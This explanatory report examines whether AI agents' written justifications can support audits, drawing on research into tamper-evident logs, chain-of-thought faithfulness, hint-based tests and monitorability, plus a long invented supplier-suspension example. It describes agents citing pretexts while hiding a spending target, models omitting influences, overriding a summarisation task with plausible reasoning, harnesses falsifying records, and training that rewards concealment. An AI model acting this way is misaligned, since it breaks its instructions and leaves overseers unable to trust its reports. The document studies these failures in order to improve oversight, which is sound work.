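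A well-designed form can make an agent check its evidence even if it doesn't expect anyone to review its justification later. The software could reject a suspension request unless it cites each invoice, the earlier invoice it supposedly repeats and the delivery notes for both. To fill in the form, the agent would have to open the delivery notes, where it might discover that the goods had arrived twice. The company would have to check that the cited documents exist, because the agent could make them up.

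The expectation of review can still influence the people around the agent. A finance director who knows that auditors will read the agent's instructions alongside its justifications may hesitate to give it a spending target. This is closer to what happened to the doctors and the officers, although they wrote their own reasons and the director would not. The studies were of people, so they don't show that expecting a review would improve anything the agent does.

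### Records that can settle a question

The argument so far holds only if the record is good enough to use. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of a usable record, which the table applies to the supplier's file.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the supplier's file would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full suspension request, including the supplier, the invoices and the amounts |
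| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, rejections, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | Every detail that the company's rule on suspensions refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Links from the suspension to the people, instructions and software behind it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

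An audit log needs to cover an action's whole lifecycle. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy.

Justifications can also change between submissions. Suppose the misdirected agent first wrote that spending was over target, an automated check rejected the request, and the agent resubmitted it citing duplicate invoices. If the file held only the final version, the request would look like an honest mistake. The rejected justification would be the most useful document in the investigation, so the company should keep every version.

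A gap in the record can also leave an auditor unable to reach a verdict. Suppose the company requires a manager to see the agent's stated reason for a suspension before approving it. If the log has no field for what the manager saw, whether the company followed this rule is *undecidable* from the record for every suspension, however many other events the log contains.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide whether an action met a policy π, and let *L* be the log. If at least one field in *F* is missing from every relevant step in *L*, then π(*L*) = ⊥, meaning undecidable. They admit this is not a deep result. In practice, it means a company has to decide which questions it wants to answer before it designs the log.

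When a rule requires the agent to give a permitted ground, the justification is one of the fields an auditor needs. This partly answers the objection that an audit verdict contains no stated reason. The justification can show that the agent gave a permitted ground, but not that the agent acted on it. It therefore cannot show by itself whether the agent complied with a rule against suspending a supplier to meet a spending target.

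### An intact log can have gaps

Tamper-evident logs make it possible to detect changes to entries after the software has written them. In a hash chain, each entry includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the previous entry. If someone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A digital signature shows which key holder signed an entry. Neither method can reveal an event that the software never recorded.

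*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed, passes every check and lists three emails to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

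Zhao and colleagues prove the general point by comparing two possible worlds. In one, every action the agent took complied with the policy. In the other, it took the same actions plus a forbidden one, which it left out of the log. The logs are identical and both pass their integrity checks, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both worlds. Either "complied" or "violated" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

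A claim of perfect compliance is easier to disprove than to support, because a single well-documented violation disproves it. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records are complete, such as logs from a gateway that every email has to pass through. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging but, as Zhao and colleagues observe, does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

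Dai and colleagues tested the limits of a hash chain by modifying an agent's *harness*, the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and writes the record. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false record. A separate ledger of the messages between harness and model exposed the falsification in every run.

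The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes that a company may omit actions from its log but never invents them. It therefore doesn't cover invented sentences, which matter a great deal for justifications. A company in a dispute has little to gain from inventing a suspension, but it might well want to invent a better reason for one that happened.

An outside record can guard against this. When Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with a model provider's copies of 708 calls, every one matched exactly. In a dispute, such copies could confirm that the agent wrote the justification when the company says it did, but not that the justification was true.

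For that, an auditor needs evidence from outside the conversation between harness and model. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the ledger of messages recorded a false pass. The researchers had also logged the test's exit code, a number that the program returns when it ends, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. In the supplier case, the warehouse's delivery records could provide this kind of evidence, as long as the agent can't edit them.

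Logs can lose material without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem, or a similar one with rejected details in a call, affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one company's model. Any justification in a rejected reply would also have been lost.

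Reading the log carefully does not reliably reveal such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the majority of a three-person panel noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched records. The researchers had refined their changes to make them hard to spot, so cruder tampering might be easier to notice. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem, because their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives every event.

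### Before the action or after the complaint

A company could save effort by asking an agent to justify its actions only when somebody complains, but the answers would be much weaker evidence than justifications written beforehand. After a complaint, the agent can tailor its explanation to the complaint, the outcome and even the wording of the question.

The agent also may not remember why it acted. If the original session has ended, a model asked about the suspension has to work from whatever the company gives it, much as a human reviewer would, and it may not be the same version of the model. It can then write a plausible explanation in the first person of a decision it doesn't remember, which makes a guess sound like a first-hand account. Within the same session, the model can consult its earlier messages, but it may still misreport what influenced it.

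Asking later lets the investigator raise questions that no form would have anticipated, such as whether the agent considered repeat deliveries. The investigator can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. If the agent cited duplicate invoices in its earlier justification but mentions the spending target when asked later, the change doesn't show which account is right, but it does give the investigator a good reason to look for the target in the agent's instructions.

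A model may write a justification before it acts but after it has chosen the action. Language models produce text in order, so if a request form puts the command before the justification, the text of the justification cannot have influenced the command. If the justification comes first, it could affect the choice, but the model may already have settled on the action in its hidden reasoning.

The company also has to be able to prove when the justification was written. A time written by the agent's own software is only as trustworthy as that software. Dai and colleagues had a public service timestamp the latest entry in their ledger, which shows that all the earlier entries in the chain existed by that date. If that date falls before the supplier's complaint, the company can show that it did not write the justification in response.

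## Whether a stated reason is the real one

A company could prove that its agent wrote "three invoices duplicate earlier ones" before the supplier complained and still not know whether the agent proposed the suspension because of the duplicates.

Rerunning the agent with and without the spending target would test one possible cause, and the same comparison gives an exact definition of faithfulness. Suppose an agent in situation *x* takes action *a*, and *f* is one feature of that situation, such as the target. If everything else stays the same, *f* contributed to the action when

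P(*a* | *x* with *f*) > P(*a* | *x* without *f*),

where P is the probability that the agent takes the action. A stated reason is faithful if it names the features that made a substantial difference and cites none that made no difference. A justification can therefore be unfaithful because it omits the spending target, or because it cites matching invoices that had no effect on the proposal.

No justification could list everything that made a difference. The suspension also depended on the supplier having an account, for example. A sensible standard requires only the factors that would change how a reader judges the action, and a spending target surely would. The comparison can also miss a cause when another would have been enough by itself. If either the invoices or the target alone would have led to the suspension, removing just one of them would not change the outcome.

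### Faithful, plausible, correct or monitorable

Three other properties of a stated reason are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

| Property | What it asks | In the supplier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the reason name what produced the action? | Did the matching invoices lead the agent to propose the suspension? |
| Plausibility | Does the reason convince a reader? | Did the manager believe it? |
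| Correctness | Is the reason true? | Had the supplier billed twice? |
| Monitorability | Can a reader detect a particular behaviour from the text? | Could an auditor tell that the agent was trying to meet a target? |

An agent that mistook repeat orders for duplicates gave a faithful reason that was incorrect. If an agent was looking for payments to hold back and happened to find real duplicates, its reason would be correct but unfaithful, and checking the invoices would not reveal that. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found a similar separation in mathematical and multi-step questions. It measured how far each step of a model's reasoning depended on earlier text that did not logically support it, and found that this was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

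An unfaithful text can still be easy to monitor. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an invented example in which a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". Its reasoning trace attributes the multiplication to a dream, then calculates the answer, 23. The dream is a false explanation, but anyone reading the trace can tell that the answer did not come from solving the original problem.

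### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness gives a model a reason to change its answer, then checks whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the approach. As *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the models' final answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

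Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

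The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 in which the model acknowledges the hint. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs, which produced 10,276 cases to assess. Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

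How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so 79.4% of the time when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

These rates are higher than those in an influential earlier study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader. A company therefore cannot assume that a published faithfulness rate for its agent's model applies to invoices.

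The test also depends on the hint having caused the switch. A model that is unsure between four options may switch to the hinted one by chance. If models don't follow the hints, the test produces no cases to examine. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than its predecessors. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that this makes the tests useless for newer models.

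Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model doesn't mention a cue. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* finds that many models that kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue also failed to mention it. But if the cue made no difference, leaving it out is not unfaithful on the definition above. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to counting the omission as unfaithful even when a hint did change the answer, arguing that this assumes a model's internal computation can be cleanly described as a step-by-step story.

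This objection is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive. It matters less for an audit, because an investigator who doesn't learn about the spending target is misled whether or not the model could have described the target's influence.

### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can plant a hint to reveal what a model's reasoning leaves out. They test whether the written reasoning affected the answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

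Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one, let the agent continue, and had another model compare the new answer with the original. The answers were nearly identical in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematics cases. In one case, the replacement step was a denial that humans cause climate change, but the agent still gave essentially its original answer.

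Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning about facts was mostly for show, but he also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in later steps. The corrected reasoning may have produced the answer, in which case the test would count sensible error correction as unfaithfulness. The size of the experiment is also unclear, since the paper describes a set of 500 queries but discusses results from 30 reasoning traces.

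Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, instead deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time. The results varied widely across 16 models. When models judged whether a review was positive or negative, 88.3% of deletions changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.4. A low rate does not prove that the reasoning was useless, because another sentence may make the same point as the deleted one.

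In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary and what would change without it, to see whether the reasoning would then matter more to the answer. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer barely moved, from 14.1% to 15.4%. The test covered only one model on 100 reviews, and longer reasoning may contain more repetition. Still, the result suggests that asking for more explanation on a form may produce a longer text without changing how the model decides.

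Alteration tests suit reasoning traces better than justifications, because an agent might choose its tool call before writing the justification. That justification may still accurately explain why the agent chose the call, just as a person can write down their real reason after making a decision.

### The trace and the answer

A required justification resembles a model's answer more than its reasoning trace, because it is addressed to someone else. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared answers with reasoning traces by searching both for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases from the hint experiment where the model had chosen the hinted wrong answer.

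| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader of the traces alone would have found the hint mentioned in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for a reader of the answers alone. Reading the answers as well as the traces would have added almost nothing, since only 48 answers mentioned a hint that the trace did not.

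The gap between traces and answers varied widely across models. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases.

Models often cited the professor openly, with 58.8% of those cases mentioning the hint in both the trace and the answer. When the hint came from a stolen answer key, 62.7% mentioned it only in the trace. The gap between trace and answer was largest, at 72.2%, for hints about the model's own earlier answer. The models may simply have left out whatever did not seem to belong in an answer. Another possible explanation is that they left out embarrassing influences, which would make a justification less likely to mention the spending target, but this fits the largest gap poorly because a model's own earlier answer is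 hardly embarrassing.

Two features of the experiment probably widen the gap. The traces were typically thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they had more chances to contain a keyword such as "source" or "pattern", perhaps in an unrelated sense. More importantly, the prompt required models to select exactly one answer and included no question about what had influenced them. A justification form requires a reason, and could include a direct question about which instructions affected the proposal. The 55.4% figure therefore does not estimate how often required justifications leave out an influence.

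It is still good evidence that the trace is the better record of what influenced a model. A company that can keep both should, especially since a difference between them may be informative. If the provider withholds the trace, the company has only the text more likely to omit an influence. Even the trace is incomplete, since neither text mentioned the influence in 11.8% of cases.

### Good reasons for doing a different task

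A model can also give a persuasive reason for not doing what someone asked. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair followed the same template, but one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A good summary would report either claim as written, because the task did not include judging whether it was true.

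When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, the model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning chains that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. The figure was 96.7% for documents on safety and social topics that conflicted with the model's beliefs. The researchers call this "rationalized override" and consider it dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible while the model has replaced the task with a different one.

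In the study, "faithful" means true to the source document, so 65.1% is not the rate at which Claude hid its reasons. Many of those chains may have been faithful by this report's definition, since Claude apparently departed from the source because it considered the claim false. GPT-4o's behavior more often resembled the supplier case. The model reasoned about the summary's structure and style without mentioning whether the claim was true, then changed the claim in the summary. Someone reading that reasoning would see no sign that the model had overridden its instructions.

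An accounts agent told only to flag suspicious invoices might also suspend a supplier. If it argued that the suspension would protect the company from fraud, the auditor would at least know that the agent had exceeded its instructions and what argument it had given. If it wrote only about how to format the suspension request, the auditor would have to find the departure from its instructions in the log.

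### One set of traces, three rates

Whether a text acknowledges an influence is partly a matter of judgement. To find out how much the judge matters, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces from his hint experiment:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", classed 74.4% of traces as faithful.
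- A combination of that search with a panel of three AI models, which voted on the traces that matched no pattern, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The methods disagreed most about traces involving the professor's view. The combined method classed 97.3% of these traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classed only 53.9% as faithful. Most of the disagreement was over whether mentioning the professor's view was enough. If a trace mentions that view and then claims to reach the same answer independently, a text search counts it as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. The choice of method also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the combined method and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

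Young does not claim that any of the three methods is right. The results undermine comparisons between published rates, including the one between his figure for DeepSeek-R1 and Chen's. But they are consistent with the finding that models omit influences, since even the method that counted the most acknowledgements found none in 17.4% of cases.

METR argues that many planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect them in the trace. METR thinks more dangerous reasoning, such as planning sabotage, is complex enough that models would probably need to write out some of the steps.

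METR researchers gave three models hard mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess. The 131 clues ranged from obvious ones to puzzles that a model could solve only by working through them in its trace. METR counted a trace as faithful, in a relaxed sense, if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of using it. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, the researchers found only three traces that plausibly did neither.

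METR also gave another AI model the question and each trace, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the answer had come from a clue. This model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, even though the models that wrote the traces often failed to acknowledge using them.

That error rate would matter in an audit, where bad cases are rare. Suppose a hidden influence drove 100 of 10,000 proposals, and a detector performed as well as METR's. It would flag about 99 of the 100, along with about 376 of the other 9,900. Investigators could manage a list of that length, but about four in five of the flagged proposals would be false alarms.

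The supplier case is also harder than METR's in one respect. When a model answers a very hard problem without working through it, the missing work reveals that it used a clue. Suspending a supplier requires no such work, because matching invoices are an ordinary reason to do it. And a spending target is a simple influence, like an obvious clue, so the agent may not need to mention it.

Judging from text whether a reasoning trace is faithful is much less reliable than detecting whether a model used a clue. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge to separate faithful from unfaithful traces in five sets of test cases. On traces from the Qwen3 model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces) was about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that also used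 the model's internal activity reached 75%. Most companies could not use this method because they cannot access the internals of the commercial models they rely on.

### Rewarding reasons that look good

Training can make stated reasons less faithful even if nobody intends it. Developers often have a *grader*, usually another model, score a model's outputs, then train the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A grader that reads only a justification can judge whether it sounds acceptable, but not whether it is the real reason for the action.

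Suppose that training rewards an agent with *r* for keeping spending under target, and that the grader deducts *c* from any justification that mentions the target as a reason for a suspension. The agent then has three options:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Suspends the supplier to meet the target and says so | *r* − *c* |
| Suspends the supplier to meet the target and cites only the invoices | *r* |
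| Does not suspend the supplier | 0 |

The agent gets the most reward by suspending the supplier without mentioning the target. The deduction only taught the agent not to mention the target, though the developer may have meant to stop the agent from using it. Increasing *c* would not help, because the deduction never applies when the agent omits the target.

Something similar seems to happen in real training, though the evidence comes from summaries, not justifications. Zahraei and colleagues compared the Tulu-3 70B model before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. On safety topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Visible hedging, which readers are more likely to notice, hardly increased.

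Rewarding only correct answers may not keep the reasoning honest either. *Lie to Me* describes work by Chen and colleagues in which training led models to exploit hints more often, but the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty, however, found that models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, such as o4-mini, depended most on their written steps. The two results are compatible, since a model can rely heavily on what it writes and still not mention a hint it used. Liu and colleagues used training to raise scores on their own measure of faithfulness without reducing accuracy, which suggests that developers can reward faithfulness if they can measure it directly instead of grading how a reason looks.

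OpenAI says it aims to hide reasoning traces from the graders it uses in training. It considers direct grading of traces one of the clearest threats to monitoring, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. But graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's investigation and mostly agreed with its analysis, which found no sign that the mistake had damaged monitorability.

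Developers routinely grade a model's visible output, including its justifications, for being clear, helpful and appropriate, so keeping graders away from traces does not protect justifications. Young hypothesizes that this difference in training could explain why answers omit hints that traces mention, but he did not test it. If he is right, an operator that also trains its agent on which justifications managers accept would widen the gap between answers and traces.

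### Less to read in newer models

The trace may not remain the better record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's more detailed model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

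OpenAI says that its concerns about Astra evading monitors rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations also found less incriminating information about misbehaviour in Astra's reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors relied partly on the traces, some of that drop could be due to less informative traces rather than better behaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning.

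Some future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. A company might then have only the model's justification, with no readable reasoning to check it against.

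## What an unfaithful justification can still show

Some conclusions about an action hold even if the agent's stated reason is not the real one. A reviewer can find them by supposing that the agent picked its reason purely for appearance and asking which conclusions would still hold. The table applies this test to the stated reason "three invoices duplicate earlier ones".

| Conclusion | Does it survive if the agent picked the reason for appearance? |
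|---|---|
| The agent proposed the suspension because of the matching invoices | No |
| The spending target played no part | No |
| The agent gave the manager this ground | Yes, if the record is intact |
| The supplier did, or did not, bill twice | Yes, once someone has checked the invoices and deliveries |
| The agent spared other suppliers with similar invoices | Yes, once someone has compared the accounts |
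| The agent cites duplicates more often at the end of the month | Yes, once someone has counted |

If an agent's justifications can be unfaithful, an auditor cannot conclude from them what led the agent to act. They can still be evidence of what did, because an agent that usually leaves out an improper influence may sometimes name it.

### Admissions and omissions

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an improper cause such as the spending target is present in 20% of an agent's suspensions. When it is present, the agent admits it in the justification 25% of the time. When it is absent, the agent wrongly admits it 1% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability of an improper cause after an admission:

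P(cause | admission) = (0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 86%

If the justification contains no admission, the probability is

P(cause | no admission) = (0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

An admission therefore raises the probability of an improper cause from 20% to 86%, while an omission lowers it only to 16%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 suspensions and repeats it for an agent that admits an improper cause 90% of the time.

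| | Improper cause present | Improper cause absent | Probability of an improper cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that admits 25%: admission | 50 | 8 | 86% |
| Agent that admits 25%: no admission | 150 | 792 | 16% |
| Agent that admits 90%: admission | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| Agent that admits 90%: no admission | 20 | 792 | 2.5% |

An omission is reassuring only if the agent would nearly always have admitted an improper cause. In the hint experiments, overall admission rates ranged from about 25% to 90% across models, and a company rarely knows where its own agent falls. Until it knows, it should treat an admission as a strong lead and an omission as very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

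How much an admission tells a reader depends heavily on how rarely the agent makes false ones. If it made them 5% of the time, there would be 40 false admissions and 50 genuine ones, so the probability that a given admission was genuine would be only 56%. A form that asks whether any spending instruction affected the proposal could increase false admissions, since a model that sees such an instruction may answer yes whether or not it mattered.

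Training can make an agent's admissions nearly worthless. If graders penalised admissions until the agent admitted only 2% of improper causes, 1,000 suspensions would produce four genuine admissions and eight false ones.

A set of justifications that mention no improper cause is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ten suspensions came from the same instructions, so that a spending target drove either all of them or none, and none of the ten justifications mentions the target. A reviewer who treated these omissions as independent would put the probability of an improper cause at about 1.5%. But an agent that has learned not to mention spending targets will leave the target out every time, so the later omissions add almost no evidence to the first.

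If a company knew how often the agent makes true and false admissions, it could use them to estimate how many improper suspensions it has missed. Let *s* be the share of improper suspensions whose justifications admit the improper cause, *f* the share of proper suspensions whose justifications falsely admit one, and *a* the share of all justifications that contain an admission. The share of suspensions with an improper cause is then (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the first example, *a* is 5.8% and the formula gives the correct 20%. The company could measure *s* and *f* by planting spending targets in test runs. If *s* were actually 50% in real work, however, the same number of admissions would imply that about 10% of suspensions were improper.

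### Checking the invoices

The agent claimed that the supplier billed twice, and the company can check this without knowing why the agent claimed it. If the warehouse received a separate delivery for every invoice, the supplier did not bill twice. A company that allows suspensions only for double billing then has to lift this one, whether the agent made an honest mistake or was looking for a pretext.

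Comparing the claim with the log can also show whether the agent already had evidence against the claim. If the agent had opened the delivery notes before it called the invoices duplicates, a lack of information can't explain the claim. The agent may still have misread the notes, so this doesn't prove an improper motive.

A true claim can still mislead by leaving out a relevant fact. An agent could correctly say that the invoices in the supplier's file show the same goods at the same price, but omit the second delivery. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the cited facts are true and whether they are enough to support the conclusion.

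### The same reason in the next case

A reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that people who give a reason therefore commit themselves, at least provisionally, to deciding the same way in other cases the reason covers. He returns to the subject in a chapter on judicial opinions in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*.

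The accounts agent's reason implies that three invoices matching earlier ones are enough to suspend a supplier. A reviewer can search the accounts for other suppliers that fit this description. Suppose there are 12 and the agent suspended only the four that were owed the most. Matching invoices can't fully explain its choices, because the other eight suppliers had them too. The company can object to the unequal treatment before it knows the cause, and it can start by checking whether the size of the debts affected the agent's choices.

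A judge who departs from an earlier reason may have to explain the departure to a higher court. But an agent with no memory of past sessions can't hold itself to reasons it gave earlier, so the company has to store those reasons and compare new proposals with old ones. It should also rerun the agent on the same case before reading much into a single difference, since a model's output can vary by chance.

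This check is weak when an agent gives a reason so narrow that it covers only one case, such as "invoices 4411, 4418 and 4425 look wrong", so the company should require the agent to state a general reason as well as cite the documents. Consistent decisions can also be bad. An agent that suspended all 12 suppliers would be treating them alike, even if some of their invoices were for repeat orders.

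### Two million police stops

A reason can look acceptable in every file and still prove unreliable across thousands of them. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, Grunwald and Fagan (2019) examined the reasons New York police officers gave for more than two million street stops between 2007 and 2012. After each stop, the officer had to fill in a form with about 20 boxes for the grounds of suspicion, including one for a stop in a high-crime area.

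The US Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that a person's presence in a high-crime area can contribute to the "reasonable suspicion" an officer needs to stop someone, though it isn't enough alone. The Court did not define a high-crime area. Still, an officer's claim that a stop happened in one is easier to test than another common ground, "furtive movements", which could describe almost anything.

Officers cited a high-crime area in 57% of stops, more often than any other ground. Grunwald and Fagan divided the city into census block groups, which average about a twentieth of a square mile. In 98% of these, officers cited high crime in at least 30% of stops. The researchers then tried to predict the claim from actual crime rates, varying the size of the area, the period and the type of crime, but their best models explained 1% of the variation.

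A yes-or-no choice on a form is hard to predict, so a low figure is not damning on its own. It is more worrying that the area's racial composition and the officer's identity both predicted the claim better than the crime rate did. After adjustment for the part of the city, about a quarter of officers in the study cited high crime in just 25% of their stops, while another 40% cited it in more than 75%.

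Officers were also less likely to make an arrest or find a weapon in stops where they had cited a high-crime area, after adjusting for the other grounds on the form. Grunwald and Fagan suggest that officers may have used the claim to make their weakest stops look lawful.

The researchers accept that officers filled in the forms afterwards and may have rationalised their decisions, and they treat the forms mainly as a record of what an officer would tell a court. The claim was about the area, so they could test it against crime data without knowing what any officer had been thinking.

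The study covers one police department and only the people its officers chose to stop. Fagan had also been an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Floyd*, a lawsuit over these stops. *High Volume Stops and Violence Prevention* (Cook, 2017) recounts that the court ruled against the police in 2013, partly because of Fagan's earlier finding that officers often lacked reasonable suspicion. According to Meares (2015), the police recorded fewer than 200,000 stops in 2013, down from more than half a million the year before. The ruling came only in August, and the order to write narratives dates from the same year, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the court caused.

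A company could run a similar test on the agent from the earlier example, which proposed 30 of its 40 suspensions in the last week of a month. Suppose delivery records confirm double billing in only 12 of those 30 suspensions, but in eight of the other ten. The agent's stated reason would then be much less reliable when a monthly target would matter most. The company would still have to look for the cause, because there could be an innocent explanation, such as suppliers sending more repeat orders at the end of the month.

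The tianpan.co blog post *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* recommends storing reasons in structured fields instead of free text to make such counts easier. The police forms were easy to count because officers ticked boxes, but a tick takes no effort and leaves little to check. Requiring both a category and the reference numbers of the supporting documents would avoid part of this problem.

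### Training that shows up in the reasons

Patterns in an AI system's justifications can also reveal something about how people trained or instructed it. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They trained one version of each model on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and another on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. An OpenAI model had written the reversed rules.

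The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, all variations on two situations. In one, an AI assistant discovers that its user is keeping a secret from a partner. In the other, an AI administrator discovers that an organisation has favoured an unqualified person over a qualified one. The models had to choose whether to conceal or reveal this information, and their answers included a rationale.

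Two of the researchers classified a sample of the rationales without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Rules or professional boundaries were the basis for 40% of the original LLaMA model's rationales, and moral principles for another 40%. After the model was trained on the reversed rules, 85% were based on self-interest, often protecting someone's reputation. The figure for Pixtral was about 65%, though many of its answers were incoherent. Qwen changed less, and its rationales were still mainly moral. Each percentage is based on about 20 answers.

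Instructions had an equally large effect. With a prompt that encouraged breaking norms, the original LLaMA model also appealed to self-interest in 85% of cases. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, all the sampled rationales from the version trained on reversed rules cited moral principles. An auditor who noticed many self-interested justifications would have good reason to investigate, but couldn't tell from the justifications alone whether the training or the instructions were responsible. A well-written prompt could also hide the effects of bad training.

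Nguyen and colleagues say they established an audit trail from the justifications to the training data. The frequencies of selected keywords in the reversed rules correlated strongly with those in the models' outputs, at 0.81 to 0.90, but the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of training ranked in roughly the opposite order in the outputs. The researchers also knew which data they had used, whereas an auditor would have to consider many possible sources.

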